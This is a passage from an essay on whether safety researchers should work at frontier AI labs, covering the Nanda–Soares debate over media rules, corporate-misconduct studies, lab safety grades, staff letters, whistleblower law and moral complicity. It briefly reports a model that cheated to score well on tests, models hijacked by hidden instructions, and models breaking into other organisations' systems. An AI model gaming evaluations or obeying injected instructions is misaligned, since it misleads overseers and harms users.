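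However, this picture does not fit easily with Nanda's worry that senior figures might come to see outspoken safety researchers as troublemakers. He was sure this had already happened to some extent. A reader replied that this was evidence against expecting much influence from inside his lab. Nanda answered that he would expect the same of decision-makers at almost any organisation that cares about its image. He added that he meant only that they would prefer employees not to speak out, not that they would seriously retaliate.

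His answer is again about the likelihood ratio, and he may be right that most executives would be annoyed. But if an interview can make an executive trust safety researchers less, then the executive's attitude to publicity affects how well those researchers can do the rest of their job. The media rule and the response to a safety warning are therefore less separate than his description of the departments suggests.

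### When a researcher challenges the rule

Soares agreed that large companies are probably incoherent, so he cared less about a first warning than about what happens after the researcher pushes back, when the company has to decide what its policy is. He thought senior figures would probably get involved if enough alignment researchers, including prominent ones, were seriously considering leaving over the issue.

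American guidance on foreign bribery uses a similar test. According to JD Supra, the 2020 edition calls a company's response to misconduct the truest measure of its compliance programme. This makes sense because writing a good policy is much easier than disciplining a manager who brings in a lot of money.

The next table divides the possible responses to a challenge into three groups. The percentages are invented, and each row starts from the original belief of 60 percent.

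| Response to the challenge | Companies that heed advice | Companies that ignore it | New belief | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the rule | 50% | 15% | 83% | 1.39 |
| Keeps the rule, without punishing anyone | 40% | 45% | 57% | 0.95 |
| Retaliates against the researcher | 10% | 40% | 27% | 0.45 |

Retaliation is four times as common among companies that ignore advice as among those that follow it. If the candidate learns that the lab retaliated against someone who challenged the rule, joining is worth only 0.45 and post B is clearly better, though joining would still pass the risk test.

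Nanda and Soares disagree mainly about the middle row. The table's assumption that many careful companies would listen to the researcher and still refuse favors Nanda's view. Soares thinks a company that refuses after hearing the argument has chosen alignmentwashing. If only 20 percent of the companies that heed advice would refuse, and most of the rest would change the rule, a refusal would lower the candidate's belief to 40 percent and the value of joining to 0.67, slightly below the value of post B.

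A careful company would probably make some concession, such as letting the researcher say once per interview that the opinion is their own. A refusal without reasons would be more worrying than one the company explained.

A candidate learns less from a lack of retaliation if nobody has tested the rule. One participant in the 2025 discussion recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at DeepMind, though in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to fear. If most employees feel that way, a company might never have to punish anyone. So a candidate should ask current and former staff whether anyone has challenged the rule and, if so, what happened to them.

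### Adding up weak signs

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose the candidate discovers five unflattering things about the lab, each only 1.2 times as common among companies that ignore advice. If the signs are independent, their combined ratio is 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5. The candidate's belief that the lab heeds advice then falls from 60 to 38 percent, and joining is worth 0.63, less than post B. It would take 24 independent signs as weak as the original media rule to have the same effect.

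Independence here means that, among companies of the same kind, having one sign doesn't make the others more likely. A rule on interviews, a rule on podcasts and a demand to edit recordings could all come from the same cautious press officer. If all five signs have a single cause, the first contributes a factor of 1.2 and the others add almost nothing, so the candidate's belief should fall only to about 56 percent. Someone with a long list of grievances against a lab can easily count one department's habits many times.

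Signs from different parts of a company are more useful. Elitzur, Small and Vyas found that banks charge companies more for loans after regulatory violations, and that the increase is larger when there are also signs of poor financial reporting. The banks apparently treat the two kinds of bad news as reinforcing each other. The study doesn't settle whether they are worried about the company's culture or about something else, such as more fines.

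### Whether misconduct in one area predicts misconduct in another

Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, tested whether ordinary companies with worse enforcement records were more likely to misreport their finances. They collected American federal enforcement actions over product safety, competition law, the treatment of workers and pollution for 4,621 firms between 1994 and 2011. They ranked each firm against others in its industry, combined the four areas and averaged the result over five years so that one bad year wouldn't count too heavily.

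A record one standard deviation worse than average was associated with a 12.5 percent higher chance that the firm would later have to correct its accounts, a 25 percent higher chance of enforcement by the financial regulator and an 11 percent higher chance of a class action by investors. These are relative increases: if 4 in 100 average firms faced enforcement, 5 in 100 firms with the worse record would. Part of the pattern seemed to follow chief executives from one firm to another, but the firm's own record still had some predictive power after controlling for this.

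So a company's conduct in one area is related to its conduct in others, but the connection is fairly weak. If a bad legal record raised the odds that a lab would ignore safety advice by the same 25 percent, the candidate's belief would fall from 60 to 55 percent, and joining would be worth 0.91. The study also counted only offences that regulators caught, and a firm under close scrutiny may be more likely to get caught for several things. The study controlled for many differences between firms, but this probably couldn't remove the problem completely.

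*Unethical Culture, Suspect CEOs and Corporate Misbehavior* (Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett, 2013) tests more directly whose conduct matters. Stock options let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Some firms secretly backdated their options by picking an earlier day when the price had been low and pretending to have granted them then. The researchers identified 261 chief executives who appeared to have benefited from backdating. In most cases, at least 30 percent of the person's option grants or exercises had fallen on the most favourable day of the month.

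Firms run by these executives were 14.55 percent more likely than similar firms to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign of manipulated accounts. They also bought more companies, and investors reacted worse to the purchases. Both patterns strengthened more after such an executive arrived than after similar firms changed chief executives, which suggests that the executive was part of the cause.

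The researchers also looked at 178 firms that seemed to have backdated options only for employees below the top executives. In those firms, they found no association with other misbehaviour. The same kind of conduct was therefore informative when it benefited the chief executive and uninformative when it didn't. (A failure to find an effect in 178 firms doesn't prove that there is none.)

A press officer's rule is probably more like the backdating at those 178 firms, so Nanda is right to make little of it. But if the chief executive punished a researcher for challenging the rule, that would deserve much more attention, as Soares thinks.

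The studies are about conduct that was illegal or at least deceptive, so they don't show that firms with strict press offices cheat more. In the published version, *Suspect CEOs, unethical culture, and corporate misbehavior* (2015), the bad behaviour occurred mainly at firms that had hired the executive from outside, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all co-founded their companies. Founders may shape a company's culture even more than outsiders do, but the study didn't test that.

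Employees' opinions may also be a useful clue. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) describes research that compared staff ratings of companies' culture with later problems in their accounts. A candidate can't see a lab's internal decisions but can read what its employees write and talk to people who have left.

### How the labs' grades compare

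The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to testing the same question on AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
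|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies that communicate openly also seem to test their models well for danger, which at first sight counts against Nanda's view. Their letter grades for information sharing and risk assessment, converted into grade points, have a correlation of about 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match.

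But this mostly reflects the gap between the three leading labs and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got C+ for risk assessment, although their grades for information sharing ranged from B- to B+. Among the lower-ranked companies, Meta beat Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in most areas but did worse than both on current harms.

The experts' grading method also makes the areas look more connected than they may be. They relied largely on public evidence, and the Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. A secretive company could therefore get low grades in every area, even if its private practices are good. An expert who admires Anthropic might also grade it generously in several areas. The institute warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is what the candidate wants to know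 about.

Other rankings show a less clear pattern. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored in the middle of a transparency index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, while IBM scored 95 out of 100. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests of the models themselves. One Google model cheated to score well in 62.8 percent of cases, but another was among the hardest to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the content it was processing. Because these results come from different models, they show little about whether Google's teams work to a common standard.

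The index is more informative about how companies' behaviour differs from their policies. Its reviewers thought that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy on paper but enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. A good written policy therefore shouldn't reassure a candidate much, even about the subject it covers.

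It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Because all four companies did this, it doesn't help a candidate choose between them, but it could make a candidate think less of all four, which matters if the alternative is a job at a government institute. Media rules could have the same effect. Even if every lab has them, a candidate who expected a really careful lab to do without them might reasonably think less of the whole industry.

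Nine companies are too few to settle any of this, and the three leading labs are certainly too few. If you ranked three labs at random on two subjects, the rankings would match one time in six. The predictions are also hard to check, because the pauses of 2026 are among the few occasions when outsiders could see a lab give up something valuable for safety. The 10 and 40 percent figures for retaliation are invented, and measuring them would require data from dozens of labs, including many that had ignored their safety staff in a crisis.

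## When a company limits what its safety staff may say

A media rule can do harm by keeping people from hearing something they need to know, even if the rule isn't evidence about a lab's safety decisions. Premise 4 of Nanda's argument is that this harm is small, because media work is a small part of what a safety researcher does. But ten hours of interviews a year might affect officials' beliefs about the danger more than the rest of the year's work affects the models.

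### How silence could keep the race going

Soares never numbered his steps, but his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Policymakers can't easily judge for themselves whether the race to superintelligence is real and dangerous, so they look to the people building the technology for signs of alarm.
2. Alignment researchers mostly sound cheerful in interviews and talk about technical problems, so listeners conclude that the scientists have things under control.
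3. Companies use alignment research as one of their main excuses for continuing very risky work.
4. Researchers who work there and sound content therefore lend the race their approval, whether or not they feel it.
5. A company that forbids them to correct this impression is using them to mislead the public. This is what Soares calls alignmentwashing.

Some lab employees answer that they can do more good by hiding their real views and letting outsiders speak out. Soares didn't think this was necessarily wrong, but he found it sketchy and thought it could be self-fulfilling. World leaders could look to the labs for a warning, not get one, and never respond, which would seem to confirm that speaking out would have been pointless.

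The evidence for step 1 is mostly second-hand. Soares said that several elected officials had found it conspicuous that people at the labs don't ask for everyone to stop. Someone who co-wrote the post that started the 2025 discussion had heard that some politicians, when told that experts fear extinction, ask whether those experts support stopping or just want more money. A reader of thezvi who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote that public statements by lab employees are very useful, because officials know they can't tell what matters and a credible signal gives them cover to act. All three want officials to take the danger more seriously, so they may be more likely to remember conversations that support their view. But it would be odd if officials ignored what the people building a technology say about it.

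### How much silence would have to cost

In the worked example, joining the lab reduces existential risk by 1 unit and outside post B reduces it by 0.7. If the candidate's silence adds more than 0.3 units of risk, post B becomes the better job. If it adds more than 1 unit, joining raises existential risk overall and fails the risk test.

The next hire would have to keep quiet too, so the candidate's silence matters only to the extent that it does more harm than the next hire's would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 lab employees speaking freely would together raise the chance of an international slowdown by one percentage point, and that a slowdown would lower existential risk by three percentage points. Their silence then forgoes 300 units of risk reduction in total, or an average of 0.3 per employee.

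If the candidate and the next hire both have average influence, the harms from their silence cancel and the media rule doesn't affect the choice. But if the candidate is a well-known researcher with five times the average influence, their silence does 1.5 units of harm, 1.2 more than the next hire's, and the net value of joining is −0.2.

So premise 4 may be true of most safety researchers but false of the famous ones. Nanda has given interviews and is better known than most. He might fairly reply that he also has more influence inside the company than an average researcher, but then his case rests on that influence and not on how little time he spends talking to journalists.

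### Nanda's case for speaking inside the company

Nanda thought public statements were a "weird distraction" for most safety researchers, because they have no public profile and their colleagues in capabilities roles don't track what they have or haven't said in public. He thought a blunt comment in a company-wide Slack channel would reach those colleagues more reliably and with less risk. He also suggested sharing the most convincing examples of current AI systems doing frightening things. He expected even this to be extremely hard, and harmful if done badly, but thought it would get easier as AI became scarier.

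This is a good answer if the aim is to change opinion inside a lab, and Soares largely accepted it for researchers without a public profile. It doesn't address step 1 of his argument, because senators don't see what staff write on Google's internal Slack.

Nanda also worried that safety researchers would lose the trust of senior managers if they caused trouble in public. He pointed out that OpenAI had had about three exoduses of safety staff and what people perceived as an attempted coup, and that the leaders of other labs had surely noticed. He thought that even a company that had decided to issue a warning would want to choose its own words and use official channels. If he is right, researchers who speak out reduce their colleagues' influence as well as their own.

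In the worked example, the candidate's influence on the lab is worth 2 units, whereas an average researcher's public voice is worth 0.3. Someone who has that much influence and would lose most of it by speaking should stay quiet, at least while they work there. Soares doubts that a company with such strict media rules would give anyone that much influence.

Some participants also thought that asking for a ban could backfire. A researcher who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development later considered it premature, fearing that early calls use up political will that people will need when the evidence of danger is stronger. One of the post's authors replied that an expert can say a coordinated stop would be better than racing, without demanding one immediately. The author gave the 2023 statement on extinction risk as an example, arguing that it didn't ask for any particular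 policy and that people can still cite it.

### Why Richard Ngo changed sides

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, used to agree with Nanda but now agrees with Soares, largely because his view of how fear of bad publicity works changed. He thinks almost everyone who objects to a controversial statement does so because they expect other people to object, rather than because of its content, and that those other people are watching everyone else in the same way.

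A researcher who keeps quiet to protect their standing may give everyone around them another reason to think the subject is forbidden. Ngo concluded that private influence tends to achieve very little in the long run and may even strengthen the taboo. A few principled people who speak honestly can have a big effect, because much of the disapproval they fear is only a guess about what others think.

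His example was Washington, where he said people trying to influence AI policy from the inside were overtaken when ChatGPT suddenly changed what everyone was willing to discuss. Another participant objected that ChatGPT changed minds by showing people what AI could do. That is evidence that demonstrations are powerful, but it is little evidence about the power of brave individuals. The objector thought the 2023 extinction statement would be a better example, and believed it had a fair amount of influence, but didn't know how much.

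Ngo also said that for a while at OpenAI he was roughly indifferent about leaving, yet still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. He suggested getting out of this state of mind by looking for something to say that would make the company's leaders look clearly unjust if they fired you for it, so that even being fired would help your cause.

Nanda already thought that labs would avoid firing people for their opinions, because it "risks creating a martyr". But he was worried about milder penalties, and Ngo's suggestion doesn't help much with those, because an employee doesn't become a martyr when a director stops asking for their advice.

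### What "Pacing the Frontier" tested

In 2025, Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees could be persuaded to ask publicly for everyone, including their own company, to be shut down. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. Akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later.

Their request was much weaker than the one Nanda had in mind. They asked the US government only to help develop tools for slowing down, because society "may need the option to buy time". They didn't ask any company to slow down then, say they would prefer the race to stop, or mention extinction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One OpenAI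 employee said when he signed that he was against stopping.

Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling", though he was glad it existed. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this isn't guaranteed. He remarked that engineers who disagreed about whether their bridge had a small or large chance of collapsing wouldn't start by promising better commutes. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". In thezvi's view, Soares's sentence was better, but the word "stop" would have lost the letter a lot of signatures.

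Signing also took less courage than Soares had asked for, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Still, 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's list, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some of them may have wanted to hide their names from strangers online more than from their managers, but the number is consistent with Ngo's memory of a fear that was hard to pin down.

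Seventy signatories left public comments, and a few went much further than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Nanda wrote only that having the option was obviously good. These comments show that some employees, though not necessarily 50, will say under their own names something close to what Soares wanted.

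In an earlier letter, from February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with their own employers at the time, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). In that respect, the letter was a harder test of employees' willingness to speak than "Pacing the Frontier", which about 550 people from the same two companies had signed by the evening it came out. The subjects are too different for a proper comparison, but it wouldn't be surprising if fewer people signed when their own company might not like it.

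The July letter got some political support. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to work together on pacing development, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The letter's signatories, however, had addressed their request to the federal government. Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that by October, executives at several labs were calling for a US-led global body to set safety standards, and the US had dismissed calls for global governance.

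### What Jacob Coxon's resignation changed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years in capabilities roles at OpenAI and Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested.

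Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of silencing him. He said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he expected competitive pressure to make it cut corners. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say to each other in private.

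That is close to what Soares had been arguing. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is one person's account, but two of Anthropic's research leads backed his description of what people there believe. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

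Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he wrote this. Soares had already mentioned him in 2025 as someone who could apparently say such things and keep his job. A candidate with offers from two labs therefore has reason to ask both about their media rules, even if the rules seem too minor to justify leaving the industry. If the research would be equally useful at either lab, the candidate could choose the one that gives staff more freedom to speak.

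Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026). According to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Other members wanted a special committee on AI or promoted a bill they had already introduced to require a human-operated "kill switch". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation.

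The people who control what Congress votes on did much less. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Nanda fears a similar reaction from senior managers.

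Within days, the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow development, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. President Trump answered that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". It is hard to say how much Coxon influenced the labs' response. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems that year, and OpenAI's leaders had given frightening warnings a few days before Coxon resigned. Events had already made people receptive, so the objection to Ngo's ChatGPT example applies here too.

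Earlier departures had mostly failed to influence Congress. Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike both gave public warnings after leaving Google in 2023 and OpenAI in 2024, respectively. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that people had given Coxon's warning many times before. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026, also wrote that humanity may not survive the AI race, but Coxon's post set off the uproar. A researcher who resigns will probably get a response more like the one Benton got.

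Some effects of a departure are slower and easier to miss. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement led the company to abandon such agreements. Coxon noticed when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, and he talked to Kokotajlo before he resigned himself. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Kokotajlo told him that quitting was the right decision. Soares had predicted that one public exit would make it easier for the next person to speak, and Coxon's case is a small example, though it took more than two years.

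Coxon's case can't settle what Nanda should do. When a pretraining researcher quits, the world loses no safety research and may even gain a little time, but when a safety researcher quits, it loses whatever their work was achieving. Coxon considered moving to a safety role at Anthropic but felt that this would still make him complicit in the race, a moral objection that doesn't depend on how much good the role would have done.

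### Leaving together

Soares thought policymakers would be much more likely to take notice if every alignment researcher resigned at once and blamed the insanity of the race. Nanda agreed that this would have an impact if they all spoke out, though he wasn't sure how much in the political climate of 2025. He doubted that companies would lose their excuse, because most people who do ordinary training work wouldn't quit, and a company could present them to policymakers as its alignment researchers.

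Nanda's reply is clever, and it also supports premise 4. If a company can replace its alignment researchers so easily for public relations purposes, one researcher's quiet presence can't add much to its respectability. But the reply works only if policymakers don't find out about the substitution, and several hundred former alignment researchers would presumably tell them.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse the firing of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. The board dismissed him on a Friday, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following Monday, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down themselves. The number of signatories soon passed 700. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

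OpenAI had given that board control of the company so that its mission could take priority over profit. So the most effective collective threat that lab employees have made so far weakened a check on a lab's chief executive. Some of the signatories may have thought this was best for safety, or that the board had behaved badly. They also had valuable shares, and Microsoft had offered all of them jobs.

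Alignment researchers couldn't easily repeat this. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the company could hardly have continued without them. Safety researchers are a small minority at any lab, and a lab could keep training and selling models for quite a while after they left. They would have to rely on what the public learned from their resignations. A reader of thezvi, commenting on "Pacing the Frontier", argued that employees' letters work when they pressure management, as in 2023, but tend to fail when aimed at government policy. The reader compared the July signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little say in what happened to the weapons.

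Staff who leave as a group can also start a competing lab. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and cited concerns about how it was governed, as 10News notes. Whether their departure made the world safer depends on the same disputed questions about careful labs and racing. If AI does more of a lab's work each year, managers will worry less about staff threatening to stop work.

### What whistleblower law covers

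California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some lab employees a right to report danger. Developers of frontier models may not punish these employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who has the power to investigate, or use a contract or policy to stop them from doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act's rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

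SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher may well qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't. The law doesn't protect anyone for talking to a journalist. A general opinion that the AI race is reckless probably isn't "specific" enough to be protected, even if the employee takes it to the attorney general. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, though mainly when they report that someone has broken the law.

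Google DeepMind is based in London, where the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who disclose dangers to health or safety. In narrow circumstances, it can also protect disclosures to the press. But the act covers disclosures of information, so it would give little protection to a researcher who only wants to express the opinion that the world should stop developing frontier AI.

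In practice, it can also be hard to tell a report from a leak. Dugan cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. When members of the New York City Council asked about this at a hearing on 5 October 2026, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she hadn't been involved and didn't know whether that was the reason. She said the company had strong policies against retaliating against employees who report safety concerns. Whether any law protects the researchers would depend on what they shared and with whom.

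The council is considering whistleblower protections of its own. One proposal, described in The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, would give people who report violations by AI companies part of the resulting fines. That could make up for some lost salary or shares. But a researcher who says on a podcast that the race is insane hasn't reported a violation, so they would receive nothing under this proposal if the company then refused to let them do more podcasts.

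## Whether lowering risk is enough to make the job right

George has just finished a PhD in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses, and that the job would go to a more eager young chemist who would probably push the research along faster. He made the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

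Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, invented George to criticize judging actions only by their results. The job George is offered passes something very like Nanda's risk test, since the world would be slightly safer with him in the post than with his rival. Williams still rejected the conclusion that George should take it. If he was right, a job can lower the risk and still be the wrong one to take, so passing Nanda's test wouldn't settle whether to take it.

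### What Williams thought utilitarians leave out

Utilitarians think the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. Williams said they would find it obvious that George should accept the job. He traced this to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George refuses and his rival develops a deadlier weapon, a utilitarian has to hold George responsible for that too.

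Williams thought people are specially responsible for their own actions. In his other example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it, but he didn't think Jim could work this out just by counting deaths. If Jim refuses and a soldier named Pedro kills all twenty, Jim could have saved nineteen of them, but he didn't make Pedro shoot.

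Williams called his objection an argument about integrity, by which he meant more than honesty. People build their lives around commitments to a cause, a person or a career, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. A utilitarian George would have to abandon it whenever other people's plans made that the most useful thing to do. Williams thought this would cut George off from his own convictions and turn him into a "channel" for everyone's projects. He was objecting to the idea that a person could run their whole life by a utilitarian calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, readers often mistake this for the claim that integrity is one more value to include in it.

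### Whether the utilitarian has an answer

A utilitarian can say that George is being squeamish, and cares more about staying out of weapons work than about the people the weapons could kill. Williams answered that George's reluctance is more than a feeling, because it expresses his belief that the job is wrong. Calling him squeamish encourages him to ignore the feeling but doesn't show that the belief is false. This is a fair answer, though someone with a mistaken belief could give it too.

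Other utilitarians, including Peter Railton and Amartya Sen, try to count integrity among the results of an action. They could point out that George might be miserable in the job, or that a society whose members drop their convictions on request would go badly. Williams replied that if taking the job is best, a consistent utilitarian must think George's guilt irrational and give it little or no weight. He also thought that George would already have given up his deepest commitment by treating it as one satisfaction among many.

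The people whom the weapons might kill could reply that it makes no difference to them whether George or his rival does the research, and that if George would do it more slowly, they would want him to take the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar objection and suggests that Williams would accept this kind of impartial concern as one consideration among several, with no fixed rule for weighing them against each other. If so, impartial concern should sometimes outweigh the others, and Williams probably thought it did in Jim's case.

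A lab job partly resembles each example. In the worked example, joining saves 8,000 lives in expectation, far more than the nineteen Jim could save. But the captives are standing in front of Jim, begging him to accept, whereas nobody can name a person the safety researcher will save. Williams asked how much this matters but didn't answer. Someone who thinks it matters very little should conclude that the researcher's reasons for accepting are stronger than Jim's.

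### How a safety researcher differs from George

George would do the research he objects to, only more slowly than his rival. A safety researcher objects to building systems that nobody can control, and the lab would pay them to make those systems controllable. The safety researcher is more like a chemist whom the weapons laboratory hires to prevent leaks. A capabilities researcher who joins to keep out somebody more reckless is most like George.

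Someone who has organised their life around preventing an AI catastrophe may find that a safety role expresses this commitment better than any other job could, but Jacob Coxon felt that even a safety role at Anthropic would make him complicit in the race. On Williams's view, both could be right, because their convictions differ. Integrity therefore gives some people a good reason to refuse lab work, but it can't support a general rule against it.

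George also has a better excuse than most safety researchers, because he badly needs the money and has no other offers. Williams admitted that readers might think he had arbitrarily removed George's alternatives. A researcher whom Google DeepMind wants to hire could usually work at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute for a lower salary, without real hardship.

Another difference counts against the researcher. The weapons laboratory wants George only for his chemistry, and he would have no public role there. An AI lab also gains something from employing people who are known to worry about AI, so its researchers may contribute to the race just by seeming content to work there.

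### What makes a contribution blameworthy

Integrity concerns what someone's own convictions allow. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit, so someone can be complicit without feeling any conflict.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that a person can share responsibility for a harm without making any difference to it. One of his examples was the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman's absence would have saved anyone. Kutz thought the airmen were still accountable for the destruction, because each intended to do his part in the raid.

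Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin gave more weight to causes. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) they argued that an accomplice must do something that contributes to the wrong, or at least could have been essential to it. They combined the main factors roughly like this:

> blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

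Responsibility depends on whether the person acted freely, and whether they knew, or should have known, that they were helping and that what they helped with was wrong. Contribution includes how central the help was and whether anyone could undo its effects. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula is still useful. It implies that someone who acted under complete compulsion gets no blame, while someone who hates what their employer is doing can still get a lot, because the first term doesn't depend on shared purpose.

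Lepora and Goodin also thought that complicity could be the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps in Zaire that the killers controlled and were using to regroup. Some agencies withdrew because their food was helping the killers, while others stayed because the refugees needed it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the agencies that stayed were complicit, which was a reason against staying, but the lives they saved could outweigh it. It follows that staying is harder to justify if an agency could have fed the same people somewhere else.

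To apply any of this to AI labs, you first have to say what the wrong is. Suppose it is racing to build systems that could kill everyone before anybody knows how to control them. (A person who thinks a careful lab does nothing wrong by competing will find nothing here to be complicit in.)

A safety researcher bears a lot of responsibility in Lepora and Goodin's sense, because they chose the job freely and understand the danger better than almost anyone. But if they would prefer the race to stop, they don't share its purpose. The remaining factor is their contribution. In the worked example, this is 1.5 units of harm from acceleration and 0.5 from endorsement, compared with 6 units of good from their research and influence. The good plausibly outweighs the complicity, provided they couldn't do as much good elsewhere.

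Kutz would ask what the researcher intends to take part in. An engineer who builds a monitor so that Google can release the next Gemini intends to help release it, and so shares some responsibility for what the model does. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and would be happy to see the release cancelled participates much less, even if the two work side by side.

A capabilities researcher is much harder to defend. Their work is central to the race, and many of them want their company to win it. The Anthropic employee who would welcome a global moratorium only partly shares this purpose, since they want Anthropic ahead mainly because other companies won't stop. That reduces the second term of the formula but leaves the first unchanged. The benefit is also less certain than the contribution, because the employee makes the models more capable every week, while the extra influence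 Anthropic gains lowers the risk only if the company later uses it well.

A press officer does little to make models more capable. They may also know less about the danger, though it is hard to claim complete ignorance when the company's chief executive has publicly compared AI to nuclear war. But if the wrong is misleading the public, a press officer who cuts a researcher's honest warning from a podcast commits it personally, and the researcher who approves the edit is the accomplice. Announcing a new voice for the chatbot doesn't involve either of them in misleading the public.

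### Imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it

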